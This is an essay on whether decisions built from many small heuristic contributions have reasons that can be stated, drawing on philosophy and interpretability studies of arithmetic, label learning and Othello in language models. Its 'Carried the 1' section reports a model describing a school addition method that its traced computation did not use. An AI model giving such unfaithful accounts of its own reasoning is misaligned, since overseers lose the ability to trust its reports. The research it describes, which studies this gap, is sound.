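# Decisions driven by many weak heuristics and whether they have reasons that can be stated

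## Reasons, causes and decisions with many small contributions

People affected by someone else's decision often ask why it was made and expect reasons. Judges give reasons for a sentence, and banks for refusing a loan. The custom is based on the assumption that a few considerations settled the matter and that the decider knows which ones. According to *Reasons for action* (Wiland, 2015), someone who acts for a reason typically knows that reason in a first-personal way.

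Some decisions result from many *weak heuristics*, simple rules or pattern detectors that each push slightly towards one output and would not settle it alone. When their contributions add up to the output and no single procedure determines it, the mechanism is a *bag of heuristics*. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) reports one in a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. When the model works out 226 − 68, many small internal units each slightly raise the score of the right answer. Human judgment may sometimes work in a similar way, as when people hold a firm moral view and cannot say why.

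Whether such a decision has a reason that its maker could truthfully report depends partly on what counts as a reason and partly on what follows from the decision having many small contributions.

### Justifying, motivating and explaining

Maria Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, distinguishes three roles that a reason can play, and in one of her examples a single fact plays all three. A drop in temperature one spring is a reason for anyone with tulips outdoors to bring them in. Mrs B brings hers in for that reason. The drop also explains why her neighbour's tulips, which were left outside, die.

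The drop was a *justifying reason* (or "normative reason") for both gardeners, a consideration that counts in favour of a decision, whether or not it moved the decider. It was a *motivating reason* only for Mrs B, a consideration in the light of which she decided. It is also part of a *causal explanation* of events in both gardens. A causal explanation of a decision is an account of what produced it, whether or not that counts in the decision's favour.

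A reason often fills some of these roles but not others. In another of Alvarez's examples, Angie misses a party because she forgot about it. Her forgetting explains her absence, but it was not a consideration she acted on, and it does not count in favour of staying away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a tax on sugary drinks, which would help to reduce child obesity. That is a good reason to introduce the tax, but it is not the reason a government acts on if it introduces the tax because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks.

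Even ordinary actions usually have more than one motive. In the encyclopedia's example, someone hoovers early in the morning because there will be no time later and also because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Neither reason would count for much unless the house needed hoovering. The noise will also disturb a considerate neighbour, and the person may weigh that and go ahead anyway. Giving "the" reason for the hoovering is therefore always a simplification, and which simplification is apt depends on what the listener already knows. In Alvarez's example, a gardener can explain that the tulips died because the spring was cold or because nobody brought them in.

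People also select from a fuller explanation when they give a short reason for a decision. A decision driven by many weak heuristics is harder to report because the heuristics may be so similar in weight that none stands out.

### Three tests for a statable reason

Call a reason *statable* if it passes three tests:

- it was at work in this decision;
- it is short enough to tell and to understand;
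- it counts in the decision's favour.

A reason for a decision must have influenced it. People ask for reasons partly in order to contest them, and there is little point in contesting one that had no influence. In the sugar tax example, "child obesity" is short and favours the tax, but it never influenced the government. If a critic spent a year proving that the tax does nothing for obesity, the government would still keep the tax.

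The length of an account also matters. A list of every contribution and its size would be accurate, but hardly anyone could check or dispute a list of 200 entries. There is no sharp limit on length. An auditor with a month to spare can take in more than a rejected applicant with a one-page letter, so the same account may be short enough for the auditor but too long for the applicant.

A reason must favour the decision, so neither Angie's forgetting nor the shares count as one. The shares are an *improper factor*, a factor that influenced a decision and should not have. "We own shares in the competitor" is easy to state, and it explains the tax without supporting it. The public may well have a claim to hear it, so a decision without a statable reason can still have a causal explanation worth demanding.

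Alvarez's notion of a motivating reason requires more than that a reason influenced the decision. The decider must also have taken it to count in favor of the decision. It is contested whether language models take anything to count in favor of a decision, but experiments can test whether a factor influenced a model's output. The looser requirement of influence can therefore apply to both people and machines.

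### How a language model adds up an answer

A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a score called a *logit*. The model then converts the logits into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit is higher than another's by *d*, that token is e^*d* times as probable, so a difference of 2.4 means odds of about 11 to 1. Researchers measure these differences in *nats*, the unit based on natural logarithms.

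For each token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In each layer, components take the current list as input and add something to it. *Attention heads* bring in information from earlier positions. A *neuron* computes one number, its activation, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Their companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives an example from the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of its neurons adds the token "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the John of the Gospel of John.

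The final list is a sum of everything that the components added, and the step from that list to the logits is approximately linear. So a logit splits, approximately, into one part per component. If c₁(X) is what the first component adds to the logit of token X, then

lead of X over Y ≈ [c₁(X) − c₁(Y)] + [c₂(X) − c₂(Y)] + … + [cₙ(X) − cₙ(Y)].

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) applies this bookkeeping, known as direct logit attribution, down to single heads and neurons.

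Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used this method on a small task. They showed models a dozen sentences, each followed by a made-up label. For example, pleasant events were labeled "foo" and complaints "bar". Given a new complaint, the model had to supply "bar". For each prompt, the contributions of all the components added up to the model's own logit to within 0.05 nats. However, the method credits each part of the score to the last component that added it, so a component that only supplied information to others gets no credit.

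*Ablation* helps with this. Researchers switch off part of the network and see how the output changes, including any effects that pass through other parts. They have to replace the missing output with something. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero, the obvious choice, is arbitrary and need not be neutral. Many researchers instead use the component's average output or its output on another input.

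The choice of replacement can decide the result, so a claim that some part "made no difference" is only as reliable as the replacement used to test it. Gao and Gao kept only the heads that their account of the task required and replaced the output of all the others at the position where the answer appears. When the replacements were averages from ordinary text, the right label's lead fell from 1.13 nats to −0.79. Keeping a random set of heads did about as badly (−0.83), as did keeping none (−0.82), so the test could not distinguish a good account from a worthless one. When the replacements came from closely matched prompts, a slightly larger set of 79 heads kept about 60% of the lead, and random sets did far worse.

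### Two decisions with the same lead

Imagine two decisions that both come out as "yes" by the same margin. Decision A has 200 factors that each count 0.1, with 112 for and 88 against. Decision B has three factors, which count +2.5, +0.3 and −0.4.

| | Decision A | Decision B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of "yes" | 11.2 − 8.8 = 2.4 | 2.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 2.4 |
| Lead without the largest supporting factor | 2.3 | −0.1 |
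| Fewest removals that reverse the outcome | 25 | 1 |

A *decisive factor* is one whose removal would by itself have changed the decision. B's only decisive factor is the one that counts +2.5. A has no decisive factor, because "yes" would still lead by 0.1 if any 23 of its supporting factors were removed. Removing 24 would produce a tie, and removing 25 would reverse the outcome.

Removing the first factor would have changed the outcome of B. Changing the outcome of A would have required removing 25 of its 112 supporting factors. Any 25 would do, and there are about 6 × 10²⁴ ways to choose them, none better than the rest as an answer. A decider who named one such set would say something true about what could have reversed the decision, but would still mislead, since the listener would naturally think those 25 factors had been special. If a factor could turn from support into opposition instead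 of vanishing, each change would move the lead by 0.2, and 13 changes would be enough.

A subtler score, the Shapley value, does not single out any factor either. This measure from game theory divides a joint result among the contributors and allows for interactions between them. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of methods for studying networks, describes how Ghorbani and Zou used it to rate neurons. In decision A the contributions add, so every supporting factor would score exactly 0.1.

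The decider could say, briefly and truthfully, that the balance was 112 to 88, but that would give a listener only a tally, with no consideration to weigh or dispute.

A serious objection to stopping here is that many of the factors may reflect the same fact. Suppose 40 of the 112 supporting factors reflect an applicant's steady job. Without the job, all 40 would disappear and the lead would fall from 2.4 to −1.6. The job is therefore decisive, even though no single factor on the list is. Whether a decision has a decisive factor depends on how finely we divide the factors.

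Gao and Gao's label task shows this in a real network. At the level of single heads, it looks much like decision A. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats, so an answer with a lead of 1.3 nats needs at least seven of them. Some heads, which Gao and Gao call readers, copy the labels of matching examples into the answer, while others, the brakes, push against whichever label came last. In Qwen3-4B, one of the three models in the study, knocking out any single head lowered the lead by at most 0.14 nats. Knocking out all the readers together lowered it by 0.74 nats, while knocking out a random set of the same size had almost no effect. In Llama-3.2-3B, Gao and Gao knocked out 288 heads one at a time, and none moved the lead by more than 0.12 nats, but knocking out 24 brakes together raised it by 1.90 nats.

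One can also look for the reason in the prompt instead of in the model's heads. When Gao and Gao swapped the two labels throughout the examples, the answer flipped, so the fact that the earlier complaints had the label "bar" affected the answer. That fact is also short and counts in favour of answering "bar", so it passes all three tests, although no head was decisive. This works because a simple rule ties the examples to the answer. A file with 200 unrelated details may have no such rule behind it, and then the objection does not help.

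### Many, duplicated or without a name

Decision A has many contributions, but it doesn't follow that they are redundant or that nobody could say what they are.

A one-at-a-time removal test can go wrong when factors are redundant. A hiker sees two forecasts, both predicting a storm, and cancels a trip. The hiker would still have cancelled after seeing only one of them, but would have gone after seeing neither. The test would wrongly suggest that neither forecast mattered. Neither is decisive, but there are only two, and the hiker has an excellent reason that can be stated, the storm. In decision A, removing any single factor also changes nothing, but this is because each factor is small compared with the lead. The 112 supporting factors could be 112 separate facts, with no redundancy among them.

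Gao and Gao tried to tell these situations apart. If the readers were copies of one another, and numerous only because each is weak, then amplifying a few should make up for removing the rest. Knocking out seventeen of the twenty readers worsened performance by 0.89 nats on prompts with rare words as labels. Multiplying the output of the remaining three by four reduced this deficit only to 0.46 nats, and multiplying it by eight made matters worse. The seventeen evidently carried information that the three lacked, so the readers were not just duplicates.

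Whether the individual contributions can be named is a separate question. For years researchers doubted that single neurons had describable roles, since a neuron often responds to inputs with no obvious connection. Recent results are more encouraging. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main role, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

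Even when every contribution to a decision can be named, there can be far too many to list for anyone. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and counted the neurons that had to be kept. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the count ranged from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. These high counts don't seem to come from a poor choice of unit, because Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be as sparse a basis as the features that researchers train separate networks to extract. However, the counts are for predicting text in general,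 and a single choice between two answers might need far fewer neurons.

Conversely, a decision can have a decisive factor that the decider cannot state. The +2.5 in decision B, for example, might come from a pattern in the data that nobody has a word for. Even if a researcher studying a model from outside gives a neuron a good name, the model may not be able to use that name. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report only a small, privileged set of its internal representations, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing.

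## Arithmetic in language models

Every correct answer in arithmetic has an undisputed justifying reason. For example, 226 − 68 is 158 because 158 + 68 is 226. If a model's explanation of a correct answer is wrong, the fault must therefore lie in how the explanation relates to what happened inside the model, not in a lack of support for the answer. Arithmetic is also a task for which researchers have examined a bag of heuristics neuron by neuron.

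The main studies examined GPT-J, released in 2021, and Llama 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, both released in 2024. The models gave the answers below without writing out any steps. They are now old, and newer models may do arithmetic differently.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and three colleagues studied four open models, mainly Llama3-8B, without training them further on arithmetic. Each prompt was a number, an operator, a second number and an equals sign. Llama3-8B has a single token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it produces the entire answer in one step. The researchers could therefore look for what raises the logit of an answer such as "158" at that step.

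They began with *activation patching*, a form of ablation that takes its replacements from another run. They ran the model on an unrelated problem, such as 21 + 17, and stored the output of every component. Then they ran it on 226 − 68 and swapped in the stored output of one component at a time. With P for a probability before the swap and P* for the same probability afterwards, they scored each component by

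effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ].

The score is high if the swap makes 38 (the answer to the other problem) more likely or 158 less likely.

Very few attention heads scored highly, and each of them copied information from one earlier position to the last. Most of the effect came from neurons in the middle and later layers. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the model's internal state, but these worked well only at the last position from layer 16 onwards.

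The components with high scores form a *circuit*, a part of the network that does a particular job. To test the circuit, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the output of each component outside it with that component's average output over arithmetic prompts. They scored the result on a scale from 0 (a model with every component averaged out) to 1 (the intact model), and the circuit scored 0.96. Researchers call this score "faithfulness", but it does not measure whether a model reports its own decisions accurately.

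The circuit needs only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, for high faithfulness, which totals about 3,200 across the 16 layers that matter. Roughly 45% of the important neurons for each operator are important only for that operator.

One neuron in layer 24 is active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. It raises the logits of all 31 numbers in that range, so it cannot select 158 by itself. If a second neuron raised the logits of numbers ending in 8, then 158, 168 and 178 would be ahead of the rest. If a third raised the logits of numbers from 130 to 160, 158 would lead. The second and third neurons are invented, but the real mechanism works the same way with far more neurons, each adding a little to the logit of 158. Some neurons respond to only one of the two operands, for example when it is even, and these often supply information to later layers instead of raising an answer's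 logit directly.

The researchers drew up a list of rules that a person could name and checked how many of the neurons followed one. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if the prompts that activated it most had an overlap above 0.6 with the prompts the rule covers. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one rule. The researchers inspected neurons that matched none and saw no clear pattern. They acknowledge that the rules are human categories, which may not be the ones the model has learned.

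### Removing the heuristics

A neuron can fit a rule without affecting the answer, so Nikankin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments. In one, they removed all the neurons of a single heuristic type, such as those that respond to an even first number, and tested the model on 100 problems to which the rule applied and 100 to which it did not. Accuracy on the problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 points, from 95% to 66%. It fell less on the others.

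The heuristic type was therefore a decisive factor in roughly three problems in ten. The researchers give two explanations for why the model still solved the rest. Some neurons do not respond to every problem their rule covers, so removing them does not affect the problems they miss. Each problem also falls under several unrelated heuristics, so when one is removed, the remaining ones still support the right answer.

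The other experiment started from a problem instead of a rule. The researchers worked out which heuristics should apply to the problem and removed the neurons that best fitted them. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with heuristics that did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the other models, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The heuristics are necessary as a group, even for problems that can be solved without any single type.

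The researchers compared 50 correct answers with 50 incorrect ones and found that, on average, more heuristic neurons were associated with the problems the model got wrong. However, the neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower on those problems. A neuron may stay inactive on a problem that its rule covers, or it may activate but add little to the correct answer's logit. The difference was small and the sample modest, so this explains the failures only loosely.

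A list of the heuristics that applied to a problem would not be enough to explain the model's answer, because the list for a wrong answer would be at least as long as the list for a right one. The list would also need the size of every contribution, and with hundreds of neurons involved, it would then be far too long to be a useful explanation.

One entry from the list, "The result lies between 150 and 180", passes all three tests because it was at work, is short, and counts in favour of 158. But it would have supported 157 just as well. The prompt also provides a reason, as in Gao and Gao's label task: it asked for 226 − 68, which is 158. Changing either number changes the answer, so this reason was at work too. But it doesn't describe the method, and it is available only when the model is right. If the model had answered 148, the error would have a causal explanation, but there would be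 no reason in favour of 148.

### "Carried the 1"

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues compared the method a model used to add numbers with the method it described. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then a current commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model in which 30 million *features* replace the neurons. A feature is a unit trained to be active only rarely, and it often corresponds to a recognisable concept. For a given prompt, they traced which features drive which others. They could then test the resulting diagram by suppressing or exchanging features in the original model.

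For 36 + 59 they found two paths running in parallel:

- On the rough path, features for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- On the exact path, features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The exact path works like the single-digit addition table that children memorise, but the rough path has no counterpart in the method taught at school.

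The researchers then asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9. The researchers also traced how the model computed 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the school method.

The reply is short, and it counts in favour of 95 because it proves that answer correct. It only partly passes the remaining test, that a reason must have helped produce the answer. The combination of 6 and 9 did produce the final 5, but the researchers found nothing that carried a 1 or added 3, 5 and 1. The rough path took the place of those steps.

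The evidence doesn't rule out that the model carried, but there is no positive evidence that it did. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures a small fraction of what the model does, so a carrying step could be hidden in the remainder. Their best causal evidence concerns the exact path. In one test, the model had to complete a citation to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with a "9 plus 9" feature, the year became 1998. This result supports the true part of the reply.

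The reply described, in the past tense, steps that the model had supposedly taken. Had it been "you can check it by adding the ones first", it could have been defended as an answer to a different question. A pupil asked "how did you get that?" may reasonably take it as a request for working that the teacher can check, and the school method is ideal for that. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text but acquired its way of adding through a separate effect of training, with nothing to make the two agree.

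A better reply would have been "the sum is somewhere near 92 and ends in 5, so it's 95." That single sentence agrees with the traced causes and supports the answer. So this decision seems to have had a reason that could be stated despite the many small contributions, but the model gave a different one. However, the two-path account is short partly because the researchers grouped related features by hand, and they describe their diagrams as highly simplified.

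### An unfamiliar algorithm?

Hundreds of neurons that look like a bag of separate heuristics might be parts of one procedure that nobody recognised. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) defend a view of this kind in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. Nikankin and colleagues studied four models, including two of the three in that paper, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the two accounts are rival descriptions of the same networks.

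The proposed procedure is called the Clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit it to Neel Nanda and colleagues, who described it in 2023 in small networks trained on modular addition. This is the arithmetic of clock faces, where 5 hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Such a network can represent each number as an angle and add the angles.

Ordinary numbers don't wrap around, so a single dial is not enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models place each number on four dials, which come full circle every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and also on a straight line. In symbols, the model's internal state for the number *a* is approximately a fixed matrix times

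[ a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) ], with one cosine and one sine for each T = 2, 5, 10, 100.

That makes nine quantities. With one dial and the line, the numbers would trace out a helix, like the thread of a screw.

The earlier sum, 36 + 59, can be found by adding angles, without any carrying. On the dial of 10, each unit is 36°. The number 36 sits at 6, which is 216°, and 59 sits at 9, which is 324°. Together they make 540°, or 180° after a full turn, which is the position of 5. On the dial of 100, each unit is 3.6°, so the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°. They add up to 342°, which is the position of 95.

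To test whether the models use these dials, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum and replaced its internal state for the first number with their nine-quantity approximation of a different number. At the most favourable layer, this raised the logit of the correct answer to the new sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's actual state for that number. A general-purpose statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.13. The dials therefore capture most of what GPT-J uses when it adds.

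They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' dial positions to the end of the prompt. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 then produce the dial positions of the sum, and later layers convert these into logits. About 1% of the neurons were enough for GPT-J to answer 80% of the problems correctly. When the researchers replaced the inputs of these neurons with fitted waves, about three quarters of the performance remained.

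On this reading, a neuron that responds to every result ending in 5 is responding to one position on the dial of 10. Nikankin and colleagues would class the same neuron as a heuristic about remainders. If the dials fully explain the model's arithmetic, then "bag of heuristics" is the wrong description, because a single procedure produces the answers. That procedure could be stated briefly by saying that the model turned both numbers into angles and added them. An engineer could check this explanation, though most people would need some help with it.

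The case is incomplete at its most important point. To get from the angles of two numbers to the angle of their sum, a network has to do something equivalent to the identity

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that neurons in the middle layers do this, but they could not isolate the computation, and they report that Nanda and colleagues could not either. Without that evidence, the waves might only be a good description of the patterns that many separate neurons respond to. Kantamneni and Tegmark also say that the Clock could be one of several methods in the same model. The dials mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. They also did worse than the general-purpose summary when GPT-J had to multiply by 1.5, divide by 5 and drop the remainder, or solve a simple equation.

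Nikankin and colleagues had already called earlier evidence of such waves a partial view, because many other kinds of heuristics take part. They also argue that a genuine algorithm would not make the mistakes the models make. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because a noisy set of dials would also be misread now and then. The finding that wrong answers receive slightly less total support fits noisy dials about as well as it fits unreliable heuristics. The fairest reading of the evidence seems to be that the models add partly by an algorithm. For multiplication and division, the evidence here offers no comparable alternative to the bag of heuristics.

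On either reading the model did not carry the one.

### The same neurons in symbols, words and code

If the heuristics were only tricks for prompts like "226 − 68 =", a model should use other tricks when the same problem is written in a different form. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* by giving three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and word problems. The form made a large difference to performance. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right as symbols, 97% as code and 65% as word problems.

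Naganna and colleagues ranked the neurons separately for each form and looked for those that ranked highly in all three. The shared proportion was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and lower-ranked neurons were more specific to one form. Removing the shared neurons quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, performance came close to the full model's when the researchers kept only the shared neurons among the top 100 to 500 per layer and averaged out the other neurons in the later layers.

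They then took problems that a model solved in one form and failed in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80–85% in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the model fails because the shared circuit has the wrong activity, not because it uses a different circuit. This evidence is weaker than the success rate suggests, because the researchers copied activity at the last position in the later layers, where the model forms its answer, and so may have copied a more or less finished answer. The removal experiments do not have this problem.

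Claude 3.5 Haiku shows similar reuse. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in tables of astronomical observations and in columns of costs, where predicting the next number required that sum. So the small contributions depend more on the sum than on how it is written. This makes it less likely that the model is only using a collection of surface tricks, and an account of its method could therefore cover more than one isolated answer.

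The neurons' classifications varied more across the three forms than the neurons themselves did. Naganna and colleagues classified each shared neuron of Llama-3-8B separately in each form, using the rules from *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. On average, 30.6% received exactly the same classification in all three, with 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication. Most of the disagreements were partial, since a neuron can fit several rules at once and the classifications overlapped substantially. Still, a neuron classified as a "range" neuron for symbols may also fit another rule in a word problem, and an explanation that named the rule would then change with the wording even though the neuron was the same.

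### How far the contributions can be named

A few years ago, unstable names for neurons would not have been surprising. In 2023, researchers on a project that Nick Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons in a language model, even by the project's most generous measure. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, reports in the 2026 essay that 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Better tools and newer model designs each explain part of the change.

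Cammarata also argues that some neurons seem to do unrelated things because, during training, they expand from their first function to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated. The middle stage connects them, although a name that covered all three would be awkward.

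The 90% figure is rough because it depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one job. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and other researchers doubt its larger conclusion. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarised an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch. In the same summary, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings is understood.

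When explaining a single decision, how many jobs a neuron does at once matters more than how many it has altogether. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output, whereas earlier work had mostly looked at what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may help with password crackers in one answer and the Gospels in another, but an explanation of the first answer can leave out the Gospels.

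Shone and Dunlap also show that a neuron's description can omit what the neuron does. Their neuron that adds "John" in both contexts already had an automated description, based on the text that activates it, but the description did not mention "John". Descriptions of arithmetic neurons could have the same gap. "Responds to an even first number" describes when a neuron is active but not its effect on 158.

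A good name should let someone predict a neuron's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by having AI agents write short descriptions of its neurons. Given these descriptions, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, as opposed to random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the activity that its description predicted, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. Both tests are stricter than the 0.6 overlap behind the 91% figure for arithmetic, and the harder one suggests that even a careful description misses about a quarter of a neuron's effect.

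Missing a quarter of each factor may matter a lot when contributions are small and the decision is close. In the earlier example, 112 factors favoured "yes" and 88 opposed it, each counting 0.1, so "yes" led by 2.4. If every description missed 27% of its factor, the descriptions would leave out about 3.0 in favour and 2.4 against. These omissions might cancel out, but nobody could tell from the descriptions alone. The calculation is only an illustration, because the 27% comes from a test of prediction error and does not translate directly into logits. But it shows how someone could describe every contribution fairly well and still be unable to say why the answer came out as it did.

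Researchers also dispute how many neurons an account would have to cover. When Tigges and colleagues switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of activations, they left untouched one block of neurons that is active for every token. inneratom-ai included that block and found that the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, and that a better selection still needs 12%. Those figures are for predicting ordinary text. For sums, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to disable Pythia-6.9B, which suggests that an account would have to cover several hundred neurons.

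Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from the goal of breaking models down completely into understandable parts. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey gave the needs of current safety work as a main reason. One of these needs arises because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A sum like 36 + 59 was always short enough to solve this way. As models solve longer problems this way too, readers will have less written working to compare with the explanation a model gives afterwards.

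## Othello moves and syllogisms in language models

The arithmetic studies left open whether hundreds of small contributions formed one procedure. Researchers know more about how the contributions combine in two other tasks. A model that predicts moves in the board game Othello uses many local rules to work out who owns each square, then uses the result to choose its moves. A model that completes syllogisms has one mechanism that follows logical form and others that respond to plausibility, and these can favour different answers.

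### Reading the board from a list of moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour stand at either end of an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of one or more of the opponent's discs. Every disc in that line then changes colour. A list of past moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns a square, because a disc may have changed colour several times since a player put it there.

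In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as E3 or C5, and the network received no board and no rules. On games outside its training data, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because another copy trained without any game that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

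They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's internal state. The probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best were wrong 1.7% of the time, while similar probes on an untrained network were wrong about 26% of the time. But only nonlinear probes worked, and these are small neural networks themselves. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a probe might compute the board instead of finding it in the model.

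Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed the worry that the probe might be computing the board itself. They trained probes to classify each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of as black or white. With these labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. A linear probe can only weight and add the numbers it receives, so it could do little of the computation itself.

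A network could represent the board without using that representation, so both teams also edited it. Li and colleagues altered the network's activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour. They then counted the legal moves on the edited board that the network missed and the illegal ones it predicted. These errors averaged 0.12 per position over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 if the edit had changed nothing. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game could reach (0.06 errors against 2.59). Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors with a simpler edit, which added a fixed "mine" or "yours" vector to the residual stream at each layer.

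These findings extend beyond one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the Othello task and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

### Many local rules

Othello-GPT cannot reconstruct the board by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would, because a game has up to 60 moves and the network has only eight layers.

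An analysis from 2024 found that OthelloGPT uses many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends that analysis. One neuron in an early layer follows the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the player who moved. The rule is often right, but it can fail when A4 was legal because of a line in another direction, since the discs on B4 and C4 then keep their colours. Neurons in later layers respond to particular patterns of discs that make a move legal.

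To find more such neurons, Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each one, a flow chart that predicts the neuron's activity after at most four questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The researchers then chose a square and a line that could make a move there legal, and removed the neurons whose trees responded to that line. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's logit fell by an average of 1.85 when the move was legal along the chosen line, and by 0.68 when it was legal along a different one. The move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34% of positions where it was legal along the chosen line, and in 8% of the others. The rules therefore affect the model's moves in the way the trees predict, but the move kept at least a tenth of its probability in most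 positions, and Singh and colleagues infer that they are missing other mechanisms.

A student project found mild evidence against the view that the model computes the board using only independent local rules. It identified circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next. Singh and colleagues regard these circuits as global and not rule-based, so their decision trees would not capture them.

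A bag of rules and a single algorithm may also differ less than they seem to. The definition of a legal move takes one sentence, but it covers 960 lines, between 15 and 18 for each of the 60 squares where a player can put a disc. An ordinary program can check them all with a short loop. A network with a fixed number of layers can't run such a loop, so it may need separate detectors for separate lines. Hundreds of neurons that each check one line could therefore be how such a network implements a single short rule. This argument applies better to the neurons that detect legal moves than to the early rule about A4, which is only a good guess.

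### One disc as the reason for a move

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) shows a position in which Othello-GPT's top prediction is C7, which is legal because it flanks the white disc on D6. Many neurons contributed to computing which player's disc was on D6, and perhaps none of them was decisive, but the move could still have a reason that can be stated.

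Beckmann and Queloz base what they call the argument from causal efficacy on the editing experiments. Changing the network's internal board changes its moves in a predictable way, so the network must rely on that board. They are concerned with whether the network represents the game, but the same evidence supports an argument about reasons. The rules that work out the owner of D6 affect the move mainly through their result. If different rules had produced the same result, C7 would still have been legal. If a researcher edits the result, the network no longer predicts C7, even though the neurons in the earlier layers behave as before. The result is therefore enough to explain why the network chose C7, without the rules that produced it.

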